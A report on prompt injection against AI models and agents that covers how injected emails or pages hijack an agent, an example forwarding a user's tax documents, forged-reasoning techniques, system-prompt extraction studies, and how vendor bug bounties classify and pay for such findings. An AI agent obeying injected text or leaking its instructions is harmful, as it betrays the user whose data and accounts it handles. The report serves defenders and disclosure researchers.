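# Reporting and fixing prompt-injection vulnerabilities: disclosure, vendor patches and what they leave open

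## What prompt injection is and how a reported flaw is handled

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft Copilot. An outsider writes text that the system treats as instructions. The text can be in an email, a web page, a shared document or a calendar invitation, and the person whose assistant reads it usually doesn't know it is there. Researchers have known about the weakness since 2022. Vendors have since made attacks considerably harder, but nobody has removed the weakness itself. When someone reports an attack, the vendor ships a fix that stops it, but an attack that is worded differently or arrives by a different route may still succeed.

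OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a hypothetical attack on Atlas, a web browser with a built-in agent (a model that can click, type and send things on the user's behalf). A user asks the agent to summarise the key points of their unread mail. One message, sent by an attacker, contains instructions to forward the user's tax documents to an outside address. The agent opens the message as part of the task, follows the instructions and sends the documents, even though the user clicked on nothing suspicious.

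### Why the model follows the email

An LLM processes a single sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and predicts the next token. The sequence includes the developer's instructions, the user's request and the full text of every email the agent opens. David C writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'". Nothing in the model enforces a boundary between instructions and data.

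Developers try to mark the difference with role tags, labels that identify one passage as the user's words and another as the output of a tool, such as a fetched email. They then train the model to follow the user and to treat tool output only as information. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether these tags work inside the model. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in each of five tags and trained a small classifier to tell from the model's internal activations which tag a passage carried. Because only the tags differed, the classifier could learn nothing else. Then they ran it on a short conversation about gardening in which every line, including the model's own earlier reasoning, sat inside user tags. In gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, the style of the reasoning passages outweighed their tags, and the classifier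 gave them an 85% probability of being the model's own reasoning and only 2% of being user text.

An attacker who can't change the tags around an email can still write the email in any style. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, Ye and colleagues found that attacks succeeded 2% of the time when the model's internals showed the least confusion about who was speaking, and 70% of the time when they showed the most. This result is only a correlation, but a second experiment comes closer to showing cause. The researchers forged passages in the style of a model's private reasoning. When they reworded the passages to remove that style but keep the argument, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

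Current models resist many of the injections that worked in 2022. Willison (2026), the developer Simon Willison's running notes, records a public challenge in which some 2,000 people sent about 6,000 emails to an assistant running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, trying to extract a secret. None of them succeeded. Willison called the result surprising but still advised against deploying a system where an injection could do irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attacker might succeed where this crowd failed. His advice seems right, and the role-tag research gives a reason for it. In one of its tests, an ordinary injected command persuaded most of the models to leak a file at most 2% of the time. Adding forged reasoning to the same command raised the rate to between 56% and 70%. The models in that study date from 2025, so the percentages may not carry over to newer ones, but the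 gap between familiar and unfamiliar attacks is more likely to hold.

### The attack chain

The theft of the tax documents has four links, and a vendor can intervene at any of them.

The attacker first gets text in front of the model, which in the case of email requires only an address. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes this kind of active delivery from passive delivery, where the attacker leaves the text on a web page and waits for someone's assistant to retrieve it. The model is then hijacked and acts on the email as if the user had written it. Because the agent already works inside the user's logged-in mailbox, the attacker needs no password to reach the tax documents. Finally, the agent sends the data out, here by forwarding a message, though a link it opens, an image it loads from the attacker's server or a call to another program's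 interface can carry data just as well.

This particular theft fails if any one link is broken. Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, uses a shorter list that he calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. These are the access, entry and exit links. He leaves out the hijack, in effect because he assumes that a determined attacker will eventually find text that works. Meta's AI researchers turned the list into a design rule, the "Agents Rule of Two", under which an agent working without human approval should have no more than two of the three properties in one session. They also widened the last property to include changing things as well as sending data out.

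The widening matters because an injection can do harm without stealing anything. In a demonstration that OpenAI built with its own automated attacker, the user asks for an out-of-office reply, and a planted email leads the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. Willison liked Meta's rule but objected that an agent that reads untrusted text and can change things is dangerous even without private data, and Meta relabelled its two-property combinations from "safe" to "lower risk". According to Poireault (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, research has already shown attacks working with only two of the properties present, said Ariel Fogel, a researcher at the security vendor Pillar Security and a contributor to the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP). Pillar sells defences, so it has an interest in the problem staying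 open, but OpenAI also expects that prompt injection will probably never be fully solved.

### Indirect injection, direct injection and jailbreaks

The inbox case is an *indirect* prompt injection because the hostile text arrives inside content that the system reads for its user. Greshake and colleagues introduced the term in 2023. They wrote that researchers had until then assumed the attacker was the person typing into the model.

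In a *direct* injection, someone types or pastes the text into the prompt itself. In September 2022, a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to answer any post mentioning remote work. Strangers began posting instructions to the bot, and it followed them in public under the company's name. A user can also deliver a direct injection by accident. Greshake and colleagues cite an exploit in which a web page secretly adds text to whatever a visitor copies from it, and the visitor then pastes everything into ChatGPT.

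In a *jailbreak*, by contrast, users try to get a model to break its own content rules, for instance to produce instructions for making a drug, and no third party has hijacked anything. Willison (2024) complained that people say "prompt injection" when they mean jailbreaking. He counts an attack as prompt injection only if an application has joined trusted text from its developer to untrusted text from somebody else, as quoted in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*.

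Security sources, including advisories, use the term "prompt injection" inconsistently. Pillar Security's *The Terminology Problem Causing Security Teams Real Risks* notes that two standard catalogues, OWASP's Top 10 for LLM applications and MITRE ATLAS, classify jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. The two attacks exploit related weaknesses in the model but have different victims, and bounty programmes often treat them differently.

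### Instance, technique and class

When a vendor announces that it has fixed a prompt injection, it may have fixed any of three things.

The *instance* is the specific email and its wording. A vendor can address the instance by blocking messages that contain the telltale phrase. David C warns against relying on lists of blocked phrases because an attacker has endless ways to rephrase.

The *technique* is the way the attacker disguised or routed the text, for example by hiding it from the human reader or phrasing it as though the user had written it. Retraining is a repair at this level. In December 2025 OpenAI gave all Atlas users a new version of the agent's model, trained against attacks that its automated attacker had found. OpenAI called those attacks a "new class", which would be a new technique in this report's terms. An update to an injection classifier, a separate model that scores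 incoming text and blocks what looks like an attack, is usually a repair at this level too, as are some hard rules in code. After a researcher got Claude to leak personal details by following a trail of links, Anthropic stopped Claude's page-fetching tool from following links it finds in the pages it fetches. That rule holds whatever the model outputs, but it closes only one route.

The *class* is the general weakness that text from strangers can steer a system with access to private data or tools. No known change to the model repairs it, but a change to the product can, if users accept a less useful product. David C quotes a principle from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. Under this principle, an inbox agent that has read a stranger's email could no longer search the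 user's files or send mail. It could still produce the summary, which might be wrong or slanted, but the tax documents would not leak. The agent also could not read a message and reply to it, which is a large part of what people want an email assistant for.

### How software security handles a report

Long before LLMs, the software industry had settled on a routine for reporting flaws, *coordinated disclosure*: the finder tells the vendor privately, and publication follows once a fix is ready or an agreed deadline has passed. CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, has documented the routine in detail. CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* adapts an international standard, ISO/IEC 30111, and in practice a case runs roughly like this:

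1. The finder sends the vendor a private report, or goes to a coordinator such as CERT/CC if the vendor does not respond.
2. The vendor triages it, which means checking that the report is accurate and ranking it against everything else in the queue.
3. The vendor develops and tests a fix, ideally a patch, and the reporter confirms that it works.
4. The flaw receives a public identifier, usually a CVE number, so that everyone can refer to the same thing.
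5. The vendor issues an advisory that describes the flaw and the remedy, and the finder may issue one too.
6. The details become public, and whoever runs the software installs the fix.

The early steps are kept secret because announcing a problem that people can do nothing about may give attackers a head start. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* describes the process as a way to reduce the adversary's advantage while the vendor works on a remedy. People regularly disagree about how long a finder should wait and how much to publish at the end.

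The last step is different for cloud services because, as CERT/CC notes, a cloud provider can be both the vendor and the party that deploys the fix. Most AI assistants work this way, so the vendor applies the fix on its own servers, and the user installs nothing and often doesn't notice the change.

Prompt injection qualifies as a vulnerability under CERT/CC's *The CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, which defines one as a condition or behaviour that allows someone to violate an explicit or implicit security policy. Any mailbox surely has an implicit policy that strangers may not forward its owner's tax documents. The routine becomes hard to apply at the third step, because it assumes a discrete defect that somebody can locate, repair and declare repaired. That assumption routinely fails for prompt injection. The guide does allow for exceptions, since it has headings for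 isolating and fixing the problem but also one called "Mitigate What You Cannot Fix".

### The comparison with SQL injection

SQL injection, the attack that prompt injection is named after, exploits a discrete defect. Programs use the language SQL to send commands to databases. Suppose a website asks for a username and pastes whatever the visitor types into an SQL command. If a visitor types a fragment of SQL instead of a name, the database can treat that data as instructions, as in the inbox example. The visitor can then change what the command does, and may be able to read or delete the whole database.

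The remedy is a parameterised query, in which the program sends the database a command with a placeholder for the username and sends the username separately. The database can then treat whatever the visitor typed only as a value to look up. A developer who rewrites the faulty line this way fixes the flaw for every possible input. David C writes that SQL injection peaked around 2010 and is now rare on websites, after a decade of breaches pushed developers towards better defaults.

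In *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, Willison (2022) hoped for parameterised prompts, which would pass the model its instructions and its data as separate parameters. A reader pointed out that one GPT-3 model already accepted the two separately, and injections placed in the data still worked. Presumably the two were separate in the interface but combined by the time they reached the model. In April 2023 Willison added a note to the post saying that parameterised prompts looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the LLM architecture of the time.

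A vendor that receives a prompt-injection report has no faulty line of code to rewrite. It can reproduce the reported attack and try to block the technique behind it. Håkon Måløy reported to Microsoft that hidden instructions in a document could make Copilot for Word copy them into new documents, where they could trigger again. According to Willison's July 2026 summary, Microsoft had had 144 days to work on a fix, and no mitigation covered the full class of attacks.

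### The first report

On 3 May 2022, Jon Cefalu of Preamble, a company that sells AI security products, emailed OpenAI to report that input text could override GPT-3's instructions. According to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022), OpenAI confirmed receipt within 30 minutes. Preamble sent further examples the next day and suggestions for reducing the risk on 19 May, and the report then stayed private for four months.

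On 11 September another researcher, Riley Goodside, posted examples of the same weakness on Twitter. Willison wrote them up the following day and proposed the name "prompt injection". Four days later, he wrote in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* (2022) that he knew how to beat SQL injection and many other exploits but had "no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection". Preamble published its report on 22 September. In a comment under Schneier on Security's *Prompt Injection Extraction Attacks Against AI Systems* (2022), Cefalu explained that it did so because the issue was all over the news and people had already used the attack in the wild.

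This chronology comes mostly from Preamble, which had an interest in showing that it found the flaw first. Selvi's *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks* (2022), written for the security firm NCC Group, gives the same order of events. Preamble followed the usual process. It reported the flaw privately, received a prompt acknowledgement and then stayed silent for a long time. In *Responsible Disclosure of AI Vulnerabilities*, it later explained that its silence had achieved little because GPT-3 had no quick, easy fix and the vulnerability was still there when other people found it.

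## Which findings vendor programmes accept

Cefalu reported GPT-3's weakness by email, but someone who finds a prompt injection today will usually go through a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reports that meet its published rules. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic each run at least one. The first three pay for an injection that harms somebody other than the tester, by leaking that person's data or acting in their name. They generally don't pay for getting a model to say something it shouldn't. Anthropic's rules never mention prompt injection, so it is harder to tell what they cover.

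All of these rules are recent. Google announced its AI Vulnerability Reward Program on 6 October 2025 in *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025). OpenAI (2026) opened a Safety Bug Bounty on 25 March 2026, alongside its existing security programme. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* began in October 2023 and was last revised on 7 April 2026. Anthropic published its current policy on 7 May 2026. Around the same time, Anthropic (2026) closed an older reporting channel and directed new reports to the bounty.

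SecurityWeek reports that OpenAI's safety programme pays up to $7,500 (*OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*) and that Google's highest base reward is $20,000 (*Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*).

| | OpenAI (safety programme) | Google (AI programme) | Microsoft (Copilot bounty) | Anthropic (bug bounty) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of rules | 25 March 2026 | 6 October 2025 | 7 April 2026 | 7 May 2026 |
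| Where to report | Bugcrowd | Google's Bug Hunters site | Microsoft's researcher portal, with the conversation ID | HackerOne |
| What counts | Hijack of a victim's agent that leaks data or does harm, at least 50% of the time | Listed harms to a victim, such as changed accounts or leaked data | Security impact on another user, rated Moderate or higher | Flaws in infrastructure and code, with a working demonstration |
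| What is excluded | Jailbreaks, harmless policy bypasses | Injection as a content issue, jailbreaks, alignment issues | Self-only injection, system-prompt leaks, content issues | Jailbreaks, harmful content, hallucinations |
| Highest payment | $7,500 | $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses | $30,000 overall, $8,000 in the category that covers injection | No reward table in the policy |
| Disclosure and legal terms | Those of the security programme, with additions | Own accounts only, no lawbreaking (earlier rules, March 2025) | Coordinated disclosure policy and legal safe harbour | Written confirmation before disclosure; safe harbour for good-faith research |

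### What an injection has to do to qualify

OpenAI's security programme accepts conventional vulnerabilities, such as flaws that let users reach data or features beyond their permissions. Its safety programme accepts problems that could cause real harm but don't meet the criteria for a security vulnerability, and the first item on its list is third-party prompt injection. The two teams triage reports together and may move a report from one programme to the other, so submitting to the wrong one probably only delays the report.

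Under OpenAI's safety rules, an injection qualifies when an attacker's text can reliably hijack a victim's agent, such as OpenAI's browser or ChatGPT Agent, and make it take a harmful action or leak the user's sensitive information. The finder must reproduce this at least 50% of the time. This threshold keeps OpenAI from spending time on flukes, but it also excludes an attack that works one time in five, even though an attacker can easily send the injection in five emails. For harmful agent behaviour that the rules don't list, the finder has to show "plausible and material harm".

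OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from its public programme but periodically runs private campaigns on particular harms, such as biological-risk content in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. The exclusion shouldn't affect a prompt-injection report if the finder identifies the attacker and the victim in the first lines.

Press accounts of Google's rules seem to conflict. SecurityWeek and *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* in Infosecurity Magazine both list prompt injections as out of scope, together with jailbreaks and alignment issues (cases where a model behaves in ways its developers did not intend). But OODA Loop reports that Google's examples of qualifying bugs include an indirect injection that makes Google Home unlock a door, and another that summarises someone's email and sends the summary to the attacker.

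Google probably excludes direct injection and accepts indirect injection when it is a means to one of its listed harms. Its earlier rules drew roughly the same distinction. A March 2025 copy of Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* accepted injections that the victim can't see and that change the victim's account, but rejected bad content that users produce in their own session. According to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*, Google's staff later conceded that the scope of AI rewards "wasn't always clear" and gave this as a reason for the new programme.

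Google's new programme has eight categories, labelled S1, S2 and A1 to A6. S1, the most serious, covers rogue actions, Google's term for attacks that change a victim's account or data "with a clear security impact". The others include leaking sensitive data, enabling phishing, stealing a model's parameters, and lastingly manipulating the victim's AI environment. A bug qualifies only if interaction with a language model or another generative system is an integral part of it, so a stolen password that opens a Gemini account would not count.

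Microsoft's bounty depends on a separate document that rates severity. The reasoning behind that document dates to August 2023, when Microsoft argued in *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* that being able to inject a prompt is not in itself a vulnerability. Microsoft counted it as one only if the injected text substantially changed the model's behaviour, and excluded cases where only the attacker saw the result.

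Microsoft's current, more specific classification rates a prompt injection Critical if it lets an attacker steal another user's data, or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf, with no interaction from the user. If the user has to click at least once, the rating drops to Important. A third entry covers an attacker who can only influence the generated output, and Microsoft assesses content problems separately, without severity ratings. It is unclear from the classification whether asking an assistant for a summary counts as interaction. In the inbox theft described earlier, the user only asks for a summary, so a finder would have good grounds to argue for Critical.

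A high rating does not guarantee a bounty. Microsoft's Copilot programme covers the consumer assistant on Microsoft's own sites, in the Edge browser, in Windows and the mobile apps, and on WhatsApp and Telegram. Researchers must test it from a personal account. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the workplace version built into Outlook, Teams and Word, is the one most likely to handle a company's confidential mail, but its dedicated bounty was narrower. That bounty ran from 17 February to 18 March 2026, was open only to participants in a live hacking event called Zero Day Quest, and accepted only Critical and Important findings. Microsoft still reviews reports that fall outside the consumer programme and may pay for them under a general award policy.

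Anthropic's policy covers "vulnerabilities in our infrastructure and code". It excludes issues with model content and responses, and gives an email address for reporting them. *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) describes a separate Anthropic scheme for universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that defeat a model's safeguards across many different requests. Data theft by prompt injection doesn't fit neatly into either scheme, because the model's response to some text triggers it, but the data leaves through tools and network access that Anthropic built. In October 2025 Anthropic first rejected a report of data theft through Claude's file-upload function as a model-safety matter, then accepted that it belonged in the programme. A finder would do well to describe such a leak as a flaw in how the product handles data, and must supply a working demonstration.

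### What the programmes pay

Researchers earn less for prompt injection than the headline figures suggest. Microsoft pays up to $30,000 for a Critical case of code injection or of unsafe deserialization, an old kind of flaw in which a program turns hostile data into live objects. It classes prompt injection as inference manipulation, which pays at most $8,000 for a Critical finding with a high-quality report and as little as $250 for a Moderate one with a poor report. The same rates apply to cross-site scripting, a common web flaw. An injection that leaks data might also qualify as information disclosure, which pays up to $12,000 in the consumer programme, but Microsoft pays only the highest award that applies.

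Google's rewards depend on the product's tier and the type of harm. It pays up to $20,000 for reports of a rogue action in a flagship product, such as Search, the Gemini apps or Gmail, and up to $15,000 in a standard product, such as AI Studio. Reports of sensitive data theft earn up to $15,000 in either tier and up to $10,000 in other products. Bonuses for a good or novel report can bring the top reward to $30,000. Particle.news' *Google Launches Dedicated AI Bug Bounty With Rewards Up to $30,000*, a news aggregator's summary, gives a limit of $5,000 for phishing, model theft and manipulation of the model's context.

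OpenAI reserves its $7,500 maximum for high-severity issues that reproduce consistently, and the report must also recommend clear steps or mitigations. That last condition is harder to meet when the finding is that the model treats the text it processes as reliable than when it identifies a specific route for data to leave, such as a link the agent should not open.

Anthropic's policy names only one sum, $100, which the company offers at its discretion for reports that lead it to document a risk and for flaws that a third party ends up fixing. Several vulnerabilities caused by one underlying issue earn one bounty. That rule is common for ordinary bugs, but with prompt injection the "underlying issue" could be prompt injection as a whole, in which case the first successful report would use up the reward for all later ones. More plausibly, Anthropic would count each separate fix as one issue,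 so that a leak through an image and a leak through an uploaded file would be two, but the policy leaves this to the company's judgement. Google's March 2025 rules likewise let the reward panel treat closely related reports as one.

### Confidentiality and legal protection

Researchers who enter one of these programmes also accept limits on testing and publication. Anthropic describes its limits in the most detail. It says it fully supports researchers' right to publish, but asks them not to disclose even the existence of a vulnerability until it has confirmed in writing that they may. The policy sets no deadline for that confirmation, though Anthropic commits to acknowledging reports within three business days. The policy also refers researchers to HackerOne's disclosure guidelines.

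Anthropic offers a safe harbour, promising not to take legal action over research done in good faith under its rules. Researchers must not attack accounts they don't own, keep any data they collect, or threaten to publish in order to get paid. To test an inbox attack, a researcher therefore needs one account to send the malicious email, another to receive it, and invented secrets to steal. Google's March 2025 rules also limited testers to their own accounts, but the legal section, which covered sanctions, taxes and obeying the law, contained no safe harbour promise.

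Microsoft applies a safe harbour, rules of engagement and a coordinated disclosure policy to all its bounties, and asks testers to put the string "MSOBB" in their account names so it can recognise them. OpenAI's safety programme follows the rules of its security programme, with some additions. For example, anyone who tests an attack through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside tools, must also comply with the terms of the company at the other end. OpenAI can't waive those terms, so testing an injection that passes through a third party's calendar or document store may require both companies' permission. HackerOne (2026), which hosts Anthropic's programmes, has published a standard safe harbour for AI research that other companies can adopt.

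### Five findings under four sets of rules

Suppose a researcher has five findings about an AI assistant. In the first, the researcher coaxes the assistant into insulting them. In the second, it reveals its system prompt, the hidden instructions its developer wrote. In the third, invisible text in a supplier's proposal makes it summarise the proposal too favourably for a manager choosing between bids. In the fourth, an email makes it send the contents of the user's inbox to a stranger. In the fifth, a web page makes it buy something the user never asked for. The table is an interpretation of the vendors' rules, and each vendor makes the final decision.

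| Finding | OpenAI | Google | Microsoft | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rude output | No | No; use the product's feedback button | No award; report as a content issue | No; use the separate email address |
| Leaked system prompt | Doubtful; perhaps as proprietary information | Doubtful; earlier rules required sensitive contents | No; not a vulnerability | Probably not |
| Skewed summary | Probably not, unless the harm is material | Probably not, unless the effect lasts | Doubtful; only the output changes | Probably not |
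| Email that leaks inbox data | Yes, if it works at least half the time | Yes, as data theft | Yes, Critical or Important | Probably, as a product flaw |
| Page that triggers a purchase | Yes, if it works at least half the time | Yes, as a rogue action | Yes, Critical or Important | Probably, as a product flaw |

The rude output is easy to classify, because OpenAI uses rude language as its example of a jailbreak it doesn't want reported. The inbox leak and the purchase are fairly easy too, although for Microsoft the product matters. An award for an inbox leak in Microsoft 365 Copilot would now depend on the general award policy, because the dedicated bounty closed in March.

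The skewed summary is harder to place. Its victim is the manager who may sign a bad contract. It demonstrates the same weakness as the inbox leak, but the researcher has shown only the first two links of the attack chain, not data access or an exit for the data. The finding would have had a better chance under Microsoft's 2023 approach, which assigned higher severity when a manipulated response was shown to other users or used in decisions affecting them. Microsoft now reserves its two highest ratings for stolen data and privileged actions. Google's March 2025 rules accepted injections into tools whose responses drive decisions that directly affect victims.

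### Leaked system prompts

Vendors disagree more about system prompt extraction than about the other four findings, and Microsoft has changed its position. In its 2023 announcement, Microsoft listed prompt extraction as a type of vulnerability whose severity depended on how sensitive the prompt was. Under its current classification, extracting a service's system prompt is not a vulnerability.

In *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) measured how common system prompt leaks are. They tested 200 applications from each of six platforms where developers publish assistants built on a language model, including OpenAI's GPT Store, ByteDance's Coze and Alibaba's Tongyi. They sent each application a set of publicly known extraction queries, repeating each query ten times. Where they could reach the developer, they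 asked whether the output was the system prompt. Otherwise, they counted a leak only if at least seven of the ten runs returned consistent text and two researchers independently agreed. By this count, 1,064 of the 1,200 applications leaked, with rates between 81% and 93.5% on the individual platforms.

The second check is weaker than the first because a model could invent the same plausible prompt seven times, but such errors would have to be very common to change the overall finding. About 52% of the developers whose applications leaked had included an instruction meant to prevent leaks.

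Every leaked prompt revealed how the application worked, which matters to a developer who doesn't want it copied but hardly to its users. Only 1.6% exposed access secrets such as API keys, the credentials one program uses to call another. In one popular travel-planning application, the developer had written the key for a mapping service into the prompt. Google's March 2025 rule, which accepted a leaked prompt only when it held sensitive information, would have covered that case but not most of the others. Microsoft's blanket statement is simpler and is defensible because nobody should put a key in a prompt, though a developer who has done so still has a real leak.

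Yang and colleagues reported their findings to all six platforms, which all acknowledged them. Alibaba and Baidu rated the leaks as medium-severity vulnerabilities and gave bounty acknowledgements. The other four assigned no formal severity. To illustrate that position, the study quotes a public OpenAI policy that model safety issues don't suit a bug bounty because they are "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed".

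### The argument over excluding model behaviour

That policy is the clearest statement of why vendors exclude model behaviour. A bounty programme depends on somebody being able to reproduce a fault, assign it to an engineer, repair it and close the report. A single insulting answer gives the engineer nothing to repair, and the same request may get a polite answer the next time. Kotsovinos and Flynn also want content complaints to go through the feedback button because it records details such as the user's context and the model version, which Google's safety teams need to diagnose the behaviour and retrain the model. This seems right for rude output, because a thousand complaints with that data are more useful for training than one well-written report.

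These rules work less well for prompt injection, because the underlying weakness is also model behaviour. A researcher might discover, as Ye and colleagues did, that a certain style of writing makes a model mistake an email for its own reasoning. The discovery could affect every product that uses the model, but under most of these rules it would probably earn nothing, because the researcher can't show a victim or a stolen file. Another researcher might notice that one product loads images from any address, use this to build a data-theft attack, and collect several thousand dollars. The vendor then blocks the images, but the model behaviour that made the theft possible remains. Rules like these steer researchers towards attacks on individual products and away from the model behaviour behind them.

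Some of the smaller clauses also make reports about broad weaknesses harder to get accepted. OpenAI will consider flaws outside its listed categories if they come with "actionable, discrete remediation steps", which a finding about a whole class of flaws can rarely offer. Microsoft excludes patterns or categories of vulnerability for which it is "actively investigating broad mitigations". Anthropic has a project to fix bypasses of the permission prompts in Claude Code, its programming agent, and warns that it will probably close new reports as duplicates if the project will cover them. These clauses are reasonable ways to avoid paying many times for one problem, but they also let a vendor stop paying for evidence about a broad weakness as soon as it starts work on a fix, before anyone knows whether the fix will succeed.

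Vendors have some good reason to favour reports that demonstrate a complete theft. They already know that models follow instructions in untrusted text, so they learn little from one more demonstration of that. From a complete theft, they learn which product is exposed, how badly, and what they can change this month. Google's early experience suggests that reports chosen in this way are useful. According to Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, the company received over 140 reports about its generative AI products in the first year, and about one in six led a product team to make a change, similar to the rate for its bounties overall. However, the figure covers all kinds of AI report, and it counts a change that blocked one route the same as one that blocked many.

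I think bounties can cover at least some model behaviour, because vendors pay for it when they want to. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* records that in May 2025 Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for each new universal jailbreak that could extract dangerous information about weapons of mass destruction. Like an injection technique, a universal jailbreak isn't a discrete bug. Google's abuse rules distinguished security vulnerabilities, which are loopholes that need a fix, from abuse risks, which are often inherent to a useful feature and need protections that limit exploitation at scale. Google also paid up to $13,337 for reports of abuse risks, on a scale that combined probability and impact.

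A vendor could do something similar for prompt injection by rewarding a technique that hijacks several of its products at a stated rate, even if the finder steals nothing. None of the four programmes clearly offers this today. Until one does, a researcher with a general finding has to show it being used in a specific theft. The report should also explain the technique, so that the engineers who fix that case at least know what else the technique could affect.

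## From report to acknowledgement: reproducing, rating and tracking

A prompt-injection report has to let an engineer who has never seen the attack repeat it, on a product that may respond differently each time. For the theft of the tax documents, a useful report would contain something like this (the details are invented):

| Part of the report | Example |
|---|---|
| Product and settings | Browser agent on a paid personal plan, default settings, model name as shown on screen, dates and times of the tests |
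| Attacker's starting position | Knows the victim's email address, has no access to the account |
| Entry point | The body of an email that the agent opens while summarising unread mail |
| Data reached | A fake tax document that the tester placed in the mailbox |
| Exit channel | A message that the agent sends to an outside address |
| Trials and successes | 50 trials in fresh sessions, 35 successes; a trial succeeds if the document arrives |
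| General weakness | After reading a stranger's email, the agent can still send private files to a new address without asking |

Whether the attack does any damage can depend on the settings. In *Your Mailbox Is Mine*, Wu, Nan and colleagues (2026) tested 63 email applications built on language models. In 57 of them, the agent could send and delete mail without asking the user. The other six required confirmation for sensitive actions, so a hijacked agent could not forward a message without the user knowing, though it could still show the user false information.

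A report needs to define a successful attack in a way that someone else can check. Wu and colleagues put made-up billing emails in a test mailbox and counted a theft only when the email arrived in the attacker's account, so an agent that said it would forward an email but didn't would not count.

The last row is the hardest to write. "The model follows instructions in emails" is true, but it gives an engineer nothing to change. Wu and colleagues disguised their emails as status messages from the mail system, so that the action the attacker wanted looked like necessary maintenance. They traced the attack's success to agents that accept such claims without checking them against the mail server, which a developer can fix. When they added such a check to their test agents, and another that the action suited the user's task, none of 480 attacks succeeded. They designed the defence around their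 own technique, so the result is weak evidence that it would stop others.

### How many trials are enough

Language models usually choose each token partly at random, so the same email can hijack an agent in one run and fail in the next. OpenAI requires a reported injection to work at least 50% of the time, but its rule sets no minimum number of trials.

A finder with 7 successes in 10 has observed a rate of 70%, which sounds comfortably above the threshold. But an attack with a true success rate of exactly 50% would do at least that well about 17% of the time. A 95% confidence interval shows how much room the data leave: it is a range of plausible true rates, from a method that captures the true rate at least 95% of the time. For counts like these the exact method, which works directly from the binomial distribution, gives the following results:

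| Successes | Observed rate | Exact 95% interval | Establishes at least 50%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 in 10 | 70% | 35% to 93% | No |
| 9 in 10 | 90% | 55% to nearly 100% | Yes |
| 15 in 20 | 75% | 51% to 91% | Yes |
| 35 in 50 | 70% | 55% to 82% | Yes |

Succeeding 7 times in 10 and 35 times in 50 are both 70% success rates, but only the larger sample rules out a true rate below 50%. An attack that worked exactly half the time would succeed at least 35 times in 50 in only about one in 300 such experiments.

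These figures assume that the finder chose the email before counting its successes. If someone instead writes 20 versions, tries each ten times and reports the best, there is about a one in five chance that at least one version will succeed seven or more times, even if every version has a true success rate of 30%. The best version should therefore be tested again in a fresh set of trials. Each trial should also start from a clean session, since an agent's memory of an earlier run changes the test.

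An attack that works one time in five falls short of the threshold, but it has about a two in three chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts. A low rate is still worth reporting because the vendor can use it to work out how many emails an attacker would need.

### When the model changes before triage

A vendor can change the model, its hidden instructions or an injection classifier on its own servers at any time, even between the report and the first attempt to reproduce it. Wu and colleagues ran the same technique against six models, with 80 trials on each. It succeeded 68 times on DeepSeek-V3.2 (85%) and 46 times on Claude Sonnet 4.6 (57.5%). By the exact method, 68 successes in 80 trials easily clear the 50% threshold, but 46 do not. These models come from different companies, whereas a vendor more often replaces a model with its own next version, so the gap illustrates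 how a model change can affect reproduction but doesn't predict how large the effect would be.

When an attack stops working during triage, the vendor may have fixed the flaw, the new model may resist that particular wording, or the triager may have been unlucky. The finder can't tell which from outside. The vendor has a better chance if it can rerun the old model, but it needs to know which model the finder tested, so the dates and times of the tests belong in the report, along with any conversation ID the product displays. It also helps to rerun the trials on the day of submission and to include a second example of the same technique in different words. If the new model resists one example but follows the other, the vendor learns that the technique still works.

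### Where reports stall

On many programmes run through platforms such as Bugcrowd and HackerOne, the platform's analysts read a report first. They check that it falls within the rules, try to reproduce the problem, and pass valid reports to the vendor's engineers. The report therefore has to convince both the analysts and the engineers, and the analysts may have little more than an ordinary user account to test with.

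A few attempts can easily miss a real attack. If an injection works 70% of the time and an analyst tries it five times, there is about a one-in-six chance that most of the tries will fail. The analyst's setup can also differ from the finder's. Wu and colleagues examined all 127 of their failed attacks. In 12, the agent asked for confirmation or further authorisation; in seven, it lacked a tool or permission that the attack needed; and in five, the software around the model broke down. In these 24 cases, nearly a fifth of the total, the setup caused the failure and the model had not clearly resisted the attack. A finder who hears that a report "does not reproduce" should ask how many times the analyst tried and with which settings.

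Duplicates are hard to define for prompt injection. Two reports might describe differently worded emails that leak data through the same kind of image link, or the same wording used to leak data through two different exit channels. An analyst who compares the emails will treat the first pair as separate and the second as duplicates, while an engineer who has to block the exit channels will do the opposite. The engineer's grouping seems more useful because it matches the number of fixes needed. A finder can encourage it by naming the exit channel in the report's title.

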